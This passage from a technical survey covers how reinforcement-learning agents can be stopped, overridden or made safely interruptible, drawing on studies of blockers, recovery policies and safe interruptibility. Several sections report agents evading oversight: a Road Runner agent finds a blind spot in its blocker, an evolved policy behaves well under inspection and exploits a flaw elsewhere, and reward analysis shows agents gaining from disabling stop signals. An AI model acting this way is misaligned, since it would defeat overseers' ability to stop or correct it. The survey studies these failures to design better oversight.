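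Shortening also affects options that people design by hand. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2014), in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options*, proved that applying the interruption rule repeatedly leads to the best result that changing the options' endings can achieve. However, each round tends to break long skills into shorter ones. They therefore added a penalty that fades as the option runs. Where the previous version of an option would have continued, the new version ends only if

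Q(s, o) < V(s) − λ^t R_max

Here t is the number of steps the option has run, R_max is the largest reward available in one step, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5 and R_max at 1, switching must be better by 0.5 after one step but by only 0.03 after five. This preserves long skills but, unlike a constant deliberation cost, makes the agent least responsive to a stop signal that arrives just after an option begins.

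*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extended interruption to agents that maximise average reward per step, a goal that suits tasks with no natural end.

### A blocker trained on human vetoes

An agent that learns only by trial and error has to cause an accident, or something like one, before it can learn to avoid it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, avoided this by having a person act as the gate at first. For about four and a half hours, an agent learned an Atari game at reduced speed while one of the researchers watched every frame and replaced any catastrophic action. They then trained a neural network, the blocker, to predict from the screen image and the proposed action whether the person would block it. The blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. The agent also received a penalty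 for each action the person or the blocker stopped.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each of three games. In *Pong*, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in *Road Runner*, it must not lose a life on the first level. Changing the action at the last moment can prevent all of these, so the overseer only had to recognise the danger, not play well. In *Pong*, the blocker always replaced a forbidden action with "up".

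Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, the *Pong* and *Space Invaders* agents caused none and still played well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell from one death per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

A third group of agents received penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked their actions. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, the reason appears to be catastrophic forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

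To test this explanation, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent behind the blocker attempted a catastrophe. It made about 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes while it was learning and 3 after they turned learning off. When they also removed the randomness from its choices, the attempts stopped. This is a good reason to keep a gate in place after the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes, since the blocker's weights no longer change and it can't forget what it learned.

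The same *Pong* blocker also worked with agents with other designs. It even stopped every catastrophe attempted by an agent whose earlier training had rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone.

*Road Runner* was harder because the agent can score more by dying at the right moment. This sends it back to part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of exploiting this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. This position looked different from most others, and the blocker failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

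The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Better labels can evidently help a great deal, but an agent that keeps learning behind a gate will still tend to find forbidden actions that the gate fails to block, whenever those actions would bring more reward.

The person's time is another obstacle. Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

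time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For *Pong*, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Training a blocker takes longer the better the agent already behaves. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would attempt to enter it about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

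The blocker responds to hazards that a human overseer has already labeled. It doesn't receive live commands, so a new order to stop would have no effect once the overseer had left.

### Learned masks and rarely used actions

A learned action mask, a newer method related to the blocker, sets the probability of some actions to zero before the agent chooses. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) masks actions that would be useless or catastrophic. During training, the game supplied the correct mask while the network learned to predict it. Afterwards, the predicted mask replaced the correct one, and the score fell only from 43.9 to 43.2. The training method gives more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour most, such as wrongly masking a rare action that the agent needs to finish the task.

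Zabounidis and colleagues also identify a way in which learning without a mask can go wrong. When training makes an action less likely in states where it is useless, the shared weights can also make it less likely in states where the agent will need it. In a state the agent has not yet reached, the probability of the action is at most

e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the total suppression so far. With ten actions, the probability starts at 10 per cent, and once K reaches 3 it is at most 0.5 per cent. The proof assumes that the action is always worse than some valid alternative in the states the agent visits, and that the network represents the two kinds of state similarly.

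The same thing could happen to a "halt" action. If an agent trains for a long time without stop signals, halting is almost always a mistake, so the agent may rarely try it by the time the first signal appears. A gate that supplies its own replacement action avoids this problem because the agent doesn't have to propose stopping.

### Trading missed stops against false stops

A blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the designer chooses the threshold above which an action is blocked. A low threshold catches more dangerous actions but also blocks more harmless ones. To miss as few catastrophes as possible, Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task.

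An invented example illustrates the choice. A gate scores 10,000 proposed actions, 100 of which it should block. The scores follow a bell curve for each group, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for harmless actions, and a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for actions it should block. Each missed stop loses 150 points, the same as hitting the bomb. The table gives the total points lost if each false stop loses 0.4 points, the most the lander loses by hovering for one frame, and if each loses 5.

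| Threshold | Missed stops | False stops | Total cost at 0.4 per false stop | Total cost at 5 per false stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1,571 | 928 | 8,155 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 225 | 1,440 | 2,475 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 13 | 3,755 | 3,815 |

Of the three thresholds, 0.3 is best when false stops do little harm, and 0.4 is best when they do a lot of harm. Moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires scores that better separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Even at 0.4, 225 of the 316 actions the gate blocks are harmless, because harmless actions are so much more common.

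If the score were an accurate probability p that the action should be blocked, the best threshold would follow directly from the costs. Blocking is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false stop / (cost of a false stop + cost of a missed stop)

With these penalties, the gate should block when the probability of danger exceeds 0.3 per cent if a false stop loses 0.4 points, or 3.2 per cent if it loses 5. A gate that blocked only above 50 per cent would allow far too many collisions.

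Small error rates also add up over an episode. At a threshold of 0.5, the gate blocks only 0.135 per cent of harmless actions. But if the errors are independent, an episode of 1,000 harmless steps has about a 74 per cent chance of at least one false stop. Missed stops may cluster, because consecutive states look alike and a gate that misses a signal at one step may well miss it at the next.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

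Always moving up works in *Pong*, but few tasks have a single safe action. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a second policy to take over when the agent is in danger. A risk critic first estimates

Q_risk(s, a) = E[ Σ γ_risk^k c_k ]

where c_k is 1 if the agent breaks a safety constraint k steps from now and 0 if it doesn't. An episode ends at the first violation. If the estimate for the proposed action is above a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy learns only from the task reward, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce the estimated risk.

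Because of the discount γ_risk, the threshold also determines how early the gate reacts. A collision certain to happen in k steps has a score of γ_risk^k. One of the navigation tasks used a discount of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.2. With an accurate critic, a certain collision would trigger the gate three steps ahead, when its score is 0.27, but not four steps ahead, when it is 0.18. The physical robot's discount of 0.55 and threshold of 0.05 would give five steps of warning.

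A machine with a lot of momentum needs a longer warning. A designer can lengthen the warning by lowering the threshold or raising the discount factor, but if the discount factor is too high, the critic becomes less reliable at separating safe states from unsafe ones.

The researchers pretrained the risk critic and the recovery policy on recorded accidents that they caused deliberately, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In one task, a simulated gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. The recording had 20,000 transitions, 363 of which contained a violation. Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 transitions, but its performance dropped with fewer, and it did much worse without pretraining.

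Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each, and on a surgical research robot, with three runs. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching the obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations, the main measure, was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation and 3 times better on the robot. Most of the competing methods used the same risk critic to train a single policy for both the task and safety, so the advantage seems to come from using a separate policy for each.

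In the block-lifting tasks, however, only the version that planned its recovery with a learned model of the environment was clearly better, and the simpler version did much worse.

A high ratio of successes to violations can also hide lost task performance. The researchers added 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so 100 successes and 4 violations give a ratio of 20.2, while 300 successes and 20 violations give 14.3. They also report the counts separately, and Recovery RL had about as many successes as the next best method, or more, on every simulated task except block lifting with a moving obstacle.

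They also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred.

| Task | Recovery active, simple version | Recovery active, planning version |
|---|---|---|
| Block lifting | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Block lifting with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

A high percentage means that the gate usually detected the danger but the recovery policy took over too late or couldn't prevent the accident, while a low one means that the gate usually failed to react. On the surgical robot, the gate failed to react in every violation, so a better recovery policy would not have helped without a better risk critic. In the block-lifting task without a moving obstacle, the critic almost always detected the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that in such cases the gate could call a human supervisor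 instead.

Recovery RL deals with hazards that appear in recorded accidents. A designer could also make the recovery policy take over whenever a person gave a stop command, without a risk estimate. But the policy has learned only to avoid accidents, so it might steer to a safe place and hand control back while the person still wanted the robot to stop.

### Paying to override a default policy

The lazy-MDPs of Jacq and colleagues penalize an agent for intervening. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. A lazy-MDP adds a lazy action, which lets a default policy decide. The agent loses κ points whenever it takes any other action. To apply this to stopping, a designer could use the go policy as the default and train the agent as the inhibitory module.

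The agent should take control when the lazy-gap is larger than the cost:

G(s) = max Q(s, a) − E[ Q(s, a) under the default policy ] > κ

If steering aside is worth 150 points and the default action, descending, is worth −50, the gap is 200 and the agent should intervene. If the way is clear and the default is only 2 points below the best action, a penalty of κ = 5 prevents the intervention. Raising κ, like raising a blocker's threshold, therefore reduces false stops but causes more missed ones.

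The penalty is the same for a small correction as for a complete reversal, so in this respect it suits stopping better than the penalty Sandbrink and Summerfield describe, which grows as the new policy moves away from the default. But it applies at every step on which the agent keeps control. With κ at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, overriding the default for one step subtracts 0.05 points, while holding a stop for 100 steps subtracts about 3.2. An agent might therefore swerve around a hazard but end a long pause too soon.

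The experiment most relevant to stopping took place in a small grid world with three rivers. The agent lost 100 points for falling into the water and earned 1 for reaching the goal. The default policy moved perfectly on land but randomly on the bridges. Whenever the penalty for taking control was below a calculated maximum, the optimal agent took control only on the bridges.

Small changes in the cost can change what the agent does. In another grid world, the agent could fetch a key and open a door to reach a treasure, or take an apple worth 0.1 points instead. The default policy was random. In results averaged over 100 runs, an agent with no cost went for the apple, one with a cost of 0.03 found the treasure, and one with a cost of 0.05 never took control. The highest useful cost is the largest lazy-gap under the default policy. A designer can estimate it in advance by running that policy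 and learning its values with Sarsa.

In the Atari game *Gravitar*, the agent scored almost as well as a standard deep Q-learning agent while controlling fewer than 10 per cent of the steps. In *Zaxxon*, it reached 80 per cent of the standard agent's score while controlling less than 30 per cent of them. Both results are averages over three runs, again with a random default. They show that many decisions in these games hardly matter, but are little evidence about overriding a skilled go policy.

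However low the cost, the agent will ignore a laboratory cue or a person's command that has no effect on reward.

### Ending an episode without a signal

Unlike the four gates, Learn to Stop (LEAST), the method from *The Courage to Stop*, has no replacement action. At each step of a training episode, it ends the episode if

Q < w × m

where m is the median value estimate at the same step of recent episodes. The weight w is the usual size of the critic's learning signal at that step divided by its current size. For a negative median, the rule divides by w instead.

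Suppose the median is 50 and the current estimate is 40. In a familiar situation, w is 1, so the threshold is 50 and the episode ends. If the critic's learning signal is twice its usual size, w is 0.5 and the threshold drops to 25. The agent then continues because it still has something to learn in that situation.

In tests with simulated walking robots, LEAST helped several standard algorithms learn faster and perform better at the end of training. On one image-based task, it reached a stable score about 30 per cent sooner. The threshold needs enough past episodes to be reliable. A four-legged robot averaged 4,718 points when LEAST started with 50 episodes and 6,836 when it started with 250. Results also varied more between runs in some cases. After a reset, the agent may return to the same unproductive path, so the method makes it explore more when early stops become frequent.

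LEAST needs to reset the environment, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible for a robot at work. Its rule is also poorly suited to external stop signals, because an agent can have a high value estimate while it heads for an unfamiliar bomb or ignores a person's order to stop.

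## How can an agent learn from experience in which it was stopped?

When a gate or a person overrides an agent that is still learning, the agent learns from the override too. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. Half of the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designer considers fetching boxes more important.

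Interruptions can also keep the agent from exploring. If a person always stopped the robot at the door, it would never learn how much reward a trip outside would bring.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong model interruptions as part of the agent, not of its environment. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(h) is the chance that the history so far, h, calls for an interruption. It is 1 if, for example, a person has just pressed a stop button.
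- θ_t is the chance that the agent responds to that call at time t.
- π_INT is the policy that then takes over, such as halting all motion.

The interruption operator combines these with the agent's own policy, π, which they call the base policy:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

If a person has pressed the button, θ_t is 0.9, and the base policy would certainly carry on, then the agent halts with probability 0.9 and carries on with probability 0.1.

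The designer builds θ_t into the agent and lets it approach 1 only in the limit, because an agent that always stopped in some state could never learn what its other actions there would lead to. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong propose, the values on the nth visit to a state are

θ = 1 − c′/√n and ε = c/√n

where ε is the chance that the base policy picks an action at random, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With m possible actions, the chance of trying a particular action at random is then at least cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so over an endless run the agent tries every action infinitely often. If θ rose as fast as 1 − c′/n, the corresponding sum would stay finite and this argument would fail. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a faster schedule could keep the guarantee.

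The schedule is very slow in the worst case. With four actions, both constants at 1 and a stop signal on every visit, it guarantees an average of only 3.6 random tries of each action in a million visits. The agent also still has a 1 in 100 chance of ignoring the signal on the 10,000th visit, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not near a real cliff.

A base policy is safely interruptible if, for any I and any π_INT, some schedule with θ_t approaching 1 gives

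V(optimal policy, h_t) − V(base policy, h_t) → 0

Here h_t is a history that the interrupted agent produced, and both values are calculated as if no more interruptions will follow. The agent must therefore learn to act as if it will never be interrupted again, and to act well from wherever an interruption has left it. A weaker version requires only that the gap between the two values, averaged over time, go to zero.

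An agent that has finished learning poses no such problem. A designer could train it without interruptions and add the operator afterwards.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and the detour

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed bounds.
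- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares don't, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
- The base policy gradually stops exploring, yet the interrupted agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

Sarsa fails even the weaker version of the definition under the same conditions. A small example without discounting shows why. An agent at a fork can take a detour worth a reward of 6 or a corridor that leads to a doorway. Going through the doorway earns a reward of 10, turning back earns 0, and both end the episode. In half of the episodes that reach the doorway, a person forces the agent to turn back.

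Both algorithms correctly learn that going through is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0. They differ in how they carry these values back to the fork. Sarsa includes the forced action, so it values the corridor at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

and learns to take the detour. Q-learning counts only the better action, so the corridor keeps its value of 10.

Sarsa would still choose the corridor if the person intervened less than 40 per cent of the time. Once it has learned the detour, nobody has reason to interrupt it, so it would look well behaved in a log of interruptions. Q-learning keeps choosing the corridor and averages 5 points while the interruptions last, one less than it would earn on the detour. If the interruptions stop, it earns 10 straight away.

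Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa repairs Sarsa by using a next action drawn from the base policy in the update, whatever the agent was forced to do. At the doorway that action is almost always "go through", so the corridor is again worth 10. Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning.

They also proved the weaker property for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run that agent, but the proof shows that even a very capable learner need not resist interruption.

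### When the interruption ends the episode

Now suppose the person switches the agent off as it reaches the doorway, which ends the episode with no reward. A final state has a value of zero, so entering the corridor leads to a value of 10 half the time and 0 the other half. Q-learning therefore also values entering the corridor at 5 and learns the detour. It was protected earlier because it ignored a poor action at the doorway, but here there is no action to ignore, and the shutdown looks like a property of the corridor.

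Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a remedy. They studied training runs that a time limit cuts short, and argued that the agent should count a state's value as zero only if the task itself has ended:

target = r, if the task has ended
target = r + γV(s′), if something outside the task cut the episode off

If the agent treats the shutdown as a cut-off, it uses the doorway's value of 10 and again prefers the corridor. It can learn that value only if it sometimes gets through the doorway. A simulated one-legged robot that treated its 200-step training limit as a cut-off learned to hop for at least a million steps.

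| What happens at the doorway in half of the episodes | Sarsa's value for the corridor | Q-learning's value for the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| A person forces the agent to turn back | 5 | 10 |
| A shutdown counts as the end of the task | 5 | 5 |
| A shutdown counts as a cut-off | 10 | 10 |

The last value for Sarsa assumes that it draws the missing next action from its own policy.

In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an interrupted agent continues the task in a simulation and collects simulated reward, so the interruption causes no loss that it could learn to avoid. The simulator must be good enough to continue the task from any point where a person might interrupt.

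*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows with a small example that deleting the interrupted episodes can make things worse. One option is worth 1/2. Another leads equally often to an outcome worth 2/3 and to one worth nothing, so it is worth 1/3 on average. If a person interrupts every time the worthless outcome occurs, and the designer deletes those episodes, the data contain only the good outcomes. The second option then appears to be worth 2/3, so the agent chooses it and needs interrupting more often than before.

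Orseau and Armstrong also consider stops that the agent can foresee, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. A robot should then prepare, for instance by putting down what it is carrying, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution. Pardo and colleagues found that agents can plan for a known ending if they receive the remaining time as an input. However, their hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because it would lose no reward by falling. A robot with advance notice of a stop might also leave its work in a bad state unless the reward covered what happened after the stop.

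### Which algorithms ignore an override?

Whether an algorithm ignores overrides or adapts to them depends mainly on whether it learns from the action the agent would have chosen next or from the action the override made it take. Q-learning, an off-policy method, ignores overrides, and Sarsa, an on-policy method, adapts to them, but on-policy methods can ignore overrides too. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* with virtual Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm that works like Safe Sarsa.

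They tested four algorithms in a tiny environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the episode and the agent loses 3 points. In 10 per cent of episodes, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose.

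| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards, and each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. Evolution strategies vary a whole policy and keep the changes that raise its total reward, without learning the value of individual actions. Here they produced a policy that behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low scores, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong.

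Ignoring overrides has a drawback too. In another test, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they treated the random actions as someone else's choices. A robot that learned this way might not protect its own motors. The designer can sometimes control whether the agent ignores such changes by choosing which action it records. If the agent records the action it intended, damage appears as a consequence of the state it is in, and Q-learning learns to avoid the damage. Q-learning ignores the change if the agent records the action that took place.

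### Learning from the stop on purpose

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from affecting what the agent learns, but a stop can contain useful information. If a person stops a robot because it is about to hit something, the robot should learn not to repeat what it was doing.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) trains agents to avoid emergency stops when the task reward is unknown, counting each stop as a reward of −1. The researchers found that the stops often provide too little information. If a supervisor stops the agent whenever it departs from the best policy, only that policy avoids every stop, but if the supervisor objects to just one bad action, many policies avoid stops, including useless ones. In their version of the lunar lander, a supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground, and an earlier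 method that learned only to avoid stops kept the craft away from the ground altogether.

Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a policy that already has some skill, π₀, and maximises

Σ γ^t [ −φ(s, a) − ω D(π, π₀) ]

where φ is the chance of a stop, D measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and ω sets how much that distance counts. This lander learned to avoid stops by landing properly. RIFT also coped better when the stops came late. However, the supervisor in these experiments was a program based on an optimal policy, and no people took part.

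RIFT agents, by design, do not meet the definition of safe interruptibility. This is suitable when a hazard triggers the stop, because the agent can avoid being stopped only by behaving better. It is much less suitable when a person commands the stop, because the person may have a reason unrelated to the agent's behaviour, like the rain in the warehouse example.

### Several agents learning together

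An agent can learn from interruptions that happen to another agent. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty for doing so, and Adam stops intervening. Adam still has full control of his own car, but he would be afraid to brake on a snowy day.

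Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over to this case because it compares the agent with an optimal policy. With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and they may never settle on a stable combination. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by how the agents learn, not by what they finally learn. It has two conditions:

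- The agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often as θ approaches 1.
- Given the agents' current Q values, the state and the action, the probabilities of the next update don't depend on θ.

Q-learning can meet both conditions if each agent observes every agent's actions and learns a value for each combination. If Adam brakes, Bob's car records the result under "Adam's car brakes" rather than attributing it to its own action. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have 1,048,576 combinations in every state.

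Agents that learn values only for their own actions can't make this distinction. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove it with a game in which two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1, and B already prefers 1. When A plays 0, the probability that it earns a point is

(ε/2) × (1 − θ)

With ε at 0.2, this is 10 per cent without interruptions and 1 per cent when θ is 0.9. So even though A uses Q-learning, what happens to B changes the value A learns for playing 0.

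To correct this, every agent needs a signal after each step showing whether any agent was interrupted, and must leave the interrupted steps out of its learning. Removing single steps works, although deleting whole episodes does not. In the model, interruption depends on the situation before the agents act rather than on the outcome, so removing a step doesn't selectively remove good or bad results. Interruptions can still influence which of several stable combinations the agents end up with, because they make some situations more common than others.

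### What neural networks and memory change

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Interruptions can make some entries change less often, but they don't alter the values those entries approach. In a neural network, states share weights, so the value estimates depend on which states the data contain. If a supervisor always takes over near the ground, the data will include few landings by the agent itself, and the network will have to estimate the values of those states from others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit the states into which interruptions push the agent. They suggest sampling more often from experience collected long after an interruption, but did not test this.

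Some deep algorithms keep part of the protection. Soft actor-critic, like Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its update from the current policy, so an override doesn't directly lower the value of the steps before it. This works only if the replay buffer stores the action the machine carried out, not the one the actor proposed. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly according to the rewards that followed its actions. Leike and colleagues note that these methods are not safely interruptible unmodified, though a simple change sometimes makes them so.

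Memory adds another difficulty. In a table, the value of an action depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. An agent with incomplete observations has to remember earlier ones, and a recurrent network stores them in a hidden state that changes at every step. During an override, the hidden state records the results of manoeuvres that the agent's own policy might never have chosen. When the agent regains control, its hidden state may therefore be unfamiliar even if its location is not.

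### Drones that resume after an override

Conrad, Panda and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated drone in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026). A pilot or an onboard safety system may briefly take over the steering, and the learned policy must then continue the flight. The override always takes effect, so the experiments measure how well the policy resumes, not whether it complies with the override.

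The drone flies at a constant 1.5 metres per second across a square 20 metres wide, and the policy controls only how fast it turns. It has to reach a destination while avoiding ten moving aircraft. It can track at most the three nearest, with delays and gaps in the data, and it sees its destination for five steps, then not for the next 40. With just three other aircraft, a network without memory reached the destination about 10 per cent of the time. The network with memory passed 75 per cent at every stage of training, up to ten aircraft.

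**Training.** The drone learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy actor-critic method. PPO collects a batch of experience and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. It then maximises the average of

min( ηÂ, clip(η, 0.8, 1.2) Â )

where Â is the advantage and η is the action's new probability divided by its old one. If a good action had a probability of 0.20, PPO gains nothing from raising it above 0.24 on the same batch. This prevents one batch from changing the policy too much.

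Conrad and colleagues introduced overrides gradually so that the drone could first learn to navigate. The share of episodes with an override rose from zero to half over the first two million of five million steps. Each override began at a random point between steps 20 and 200 and lasted 5 to 20 steps (0.5 to 2 seconds). One of four programs took over: a simple avoidance rule, a planner with perfect information, a controller that only steered away from traffic, or an antagonist that steered towards traffic and away from the destination.

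During an override, the network keeps receiving observations and proposing actions, although the drone doesn't carry them out. This keeps the network's memory up to date with the traffic and the drone's new position. The network also receives its own last proposal and a flag that is 1 if an outside controller overrode that proposal. Without the flag, the network could detect that the drone had turned but not that an outside controller had turned it. The flag doesn't identify the controller or explain why it intervened.

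PPO leaves overridden steps out of the actor's advantage-based updates by setting their advantage to zero:

Ã = Â if the policy was in control, otherwise 0

Suppose the network proposes turning left, the supervisor turns right, and the drone avoids a collision. The advantage is high, so without this mask PPO would make turning left more likely. The critic still learns from these steps because it has to predict what happens when overrides occur.

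The mask doesn't make PPO safely interruptible, however. In the corridor example, the critic would learn that the doorway is worth 5, since the agent has to turn back half the time. The mask removes the forced step at the doorway but not the earlier choice at the fork, so the agent would still learn the detour. In the drone's training, overrides began at random times regardless of what the drone was doing, so it had little to gain by avoiding particular situations. Training with a pilot who always intervened in the same situations could bring the bias back.

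Conrad and colleagues compared a standard recurrent network with three networks that process the flag and the last proposal separately from the other observations. They trained all four with the same overrides.

| Design | How it uses the information about overrides |
|---|---|
| Dual feature | Combines it with the other observations in one memory |
| Dual memory | Keeps it in a second memory and combines the two when choosing an action |
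| Gated | Uses it to strengthen, weaken or shift the other observations before they enter memory |

To test them, the researchers ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. The main tests used overrides of 10 or 20 steps, with 500 pairs of flights for each setting. A mission counted as lost if it succeeded without the override and failed with it.

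| Measure | Standard network | The three new designs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra collisions after a scheduled override | 15% | 4–6% |
| Missions lost after a scheduled override | 23% | 7–14% |
| Missions lost when nearby traffic made an override more likely | 47% | 24–38% |
| Missions lost when a person took over | 65% | 21–25% |

With scheduled overrides, the best results were 74 per cent fewer collisions and 69 per cent fewer lost missions, with no loss of performance on uninterrupted flights. The dual-feature and gated designs did best overall. When nearby traffic always triggered an override, they lost 24 and 29 per cent of missions respectively, while the dual-memory design lost about 47 per cent, little better than the standard network. The dual-feature design is the simplest of the three, so letting information about the override shape the main memory seems to matter more than having an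 elaborate architecture.

An override also moves the drone, so Conrad and colleagues tested whether memory was part of the problem. They copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one, leaving the drone where it was. This raised the collision rate by 4.6 per cent. Erasing the memory when the policy regained control made collisions more common, because the drone also lost useful information about traffic and its destination.

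A long override did more harm than several short ones. In one set of tests, a single override of 20 steps caused failure in 48 per cent of missions that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about 30 per cent for four overrides of five steps. Short periods of normal control may let the network's memory recover. A supervisor might therefore do less damage by briefly handing back control during a long intervention, if that were safe.

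The measure of lost missions overstates the net harm of overrides because it doesn't subtract missions that would have failed without an override. The researchers also excluded pairs with a collision in the first 15 steps (1.5 seconds) after the override, to avoid blaming the policy for a supervisor's mistakes. But a disturbed memory could do the most harm during those steps, so the results may omit some of the failures that the new designs should prevent.

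The test with a person had one operator and 40 interrupted flights per design. Conrad and colleagues also call for more training runs with different random seeds, three-dimensional flight and realistic communication delays.

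## When does the task reward work against stopping?

In Conrad and colleagues' drone experiments, an override always took effect. If an agent has to carry out the stop itself, or can do something to prevent it, its behaviour depends on the reward. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 100 points, stopping is worth 0, and ignoring the signal costs 150 points with probability p. Ignoring the signal is then worth

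100 − 150p

An agent that maximises reward obeys only when this is negative, so p must exceed two thirds. The lander's break-even point was lower, at 40 per cent, because a lander that hits the bomb also loses the 100 points for landing, which the agent keeps here.

For a hazard, p is the chance of an accident. In a laboratory task, the experimenter chooses p. For a person's command, p is the chance that disobedience leads to a penalty in the agent's reward, so p is zero if disobedience is never penalized.

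The break-even point also depends on timing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 100 points are worth only 37 to an agent 100 steps from finishing, so if the penalty would come immediately, the agent obeys once p exceeds 24 per cent. The agent is hardest to stop when it has almost finished. If the penalty arrives 50 steps after the disobedience, it counts for only 91 points, so an agent about to finish will ignore the signal even when the penalty is certain.

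Raising p or the penalty can make the agent obey, but it also gives the agent a reason to keep the signal from appearing.

| p | Value of ignoring the signal | What the agent does | Gain if the signal never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Ignores it | 0 |
| 1/3 | 50 | Ignores it | 50 |
| 2/3 | 0 | Either | 100 |
| 1 | −50 | Obeys | 100 |

If the signal appears in half of all episodes and p is 1, the obedient agent averages 50 points. It would score higher by disabling the signal whenever doing so lost it fewer than 50 points.

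### Giving the gate its own objective

A separate gate network makes the same comparison as the agent if both learn to maximise the task reward. Blocking the action is worth 0 and allowing it is worth 100 − 150p, so the gate blocks only when p exceeds two thirds.

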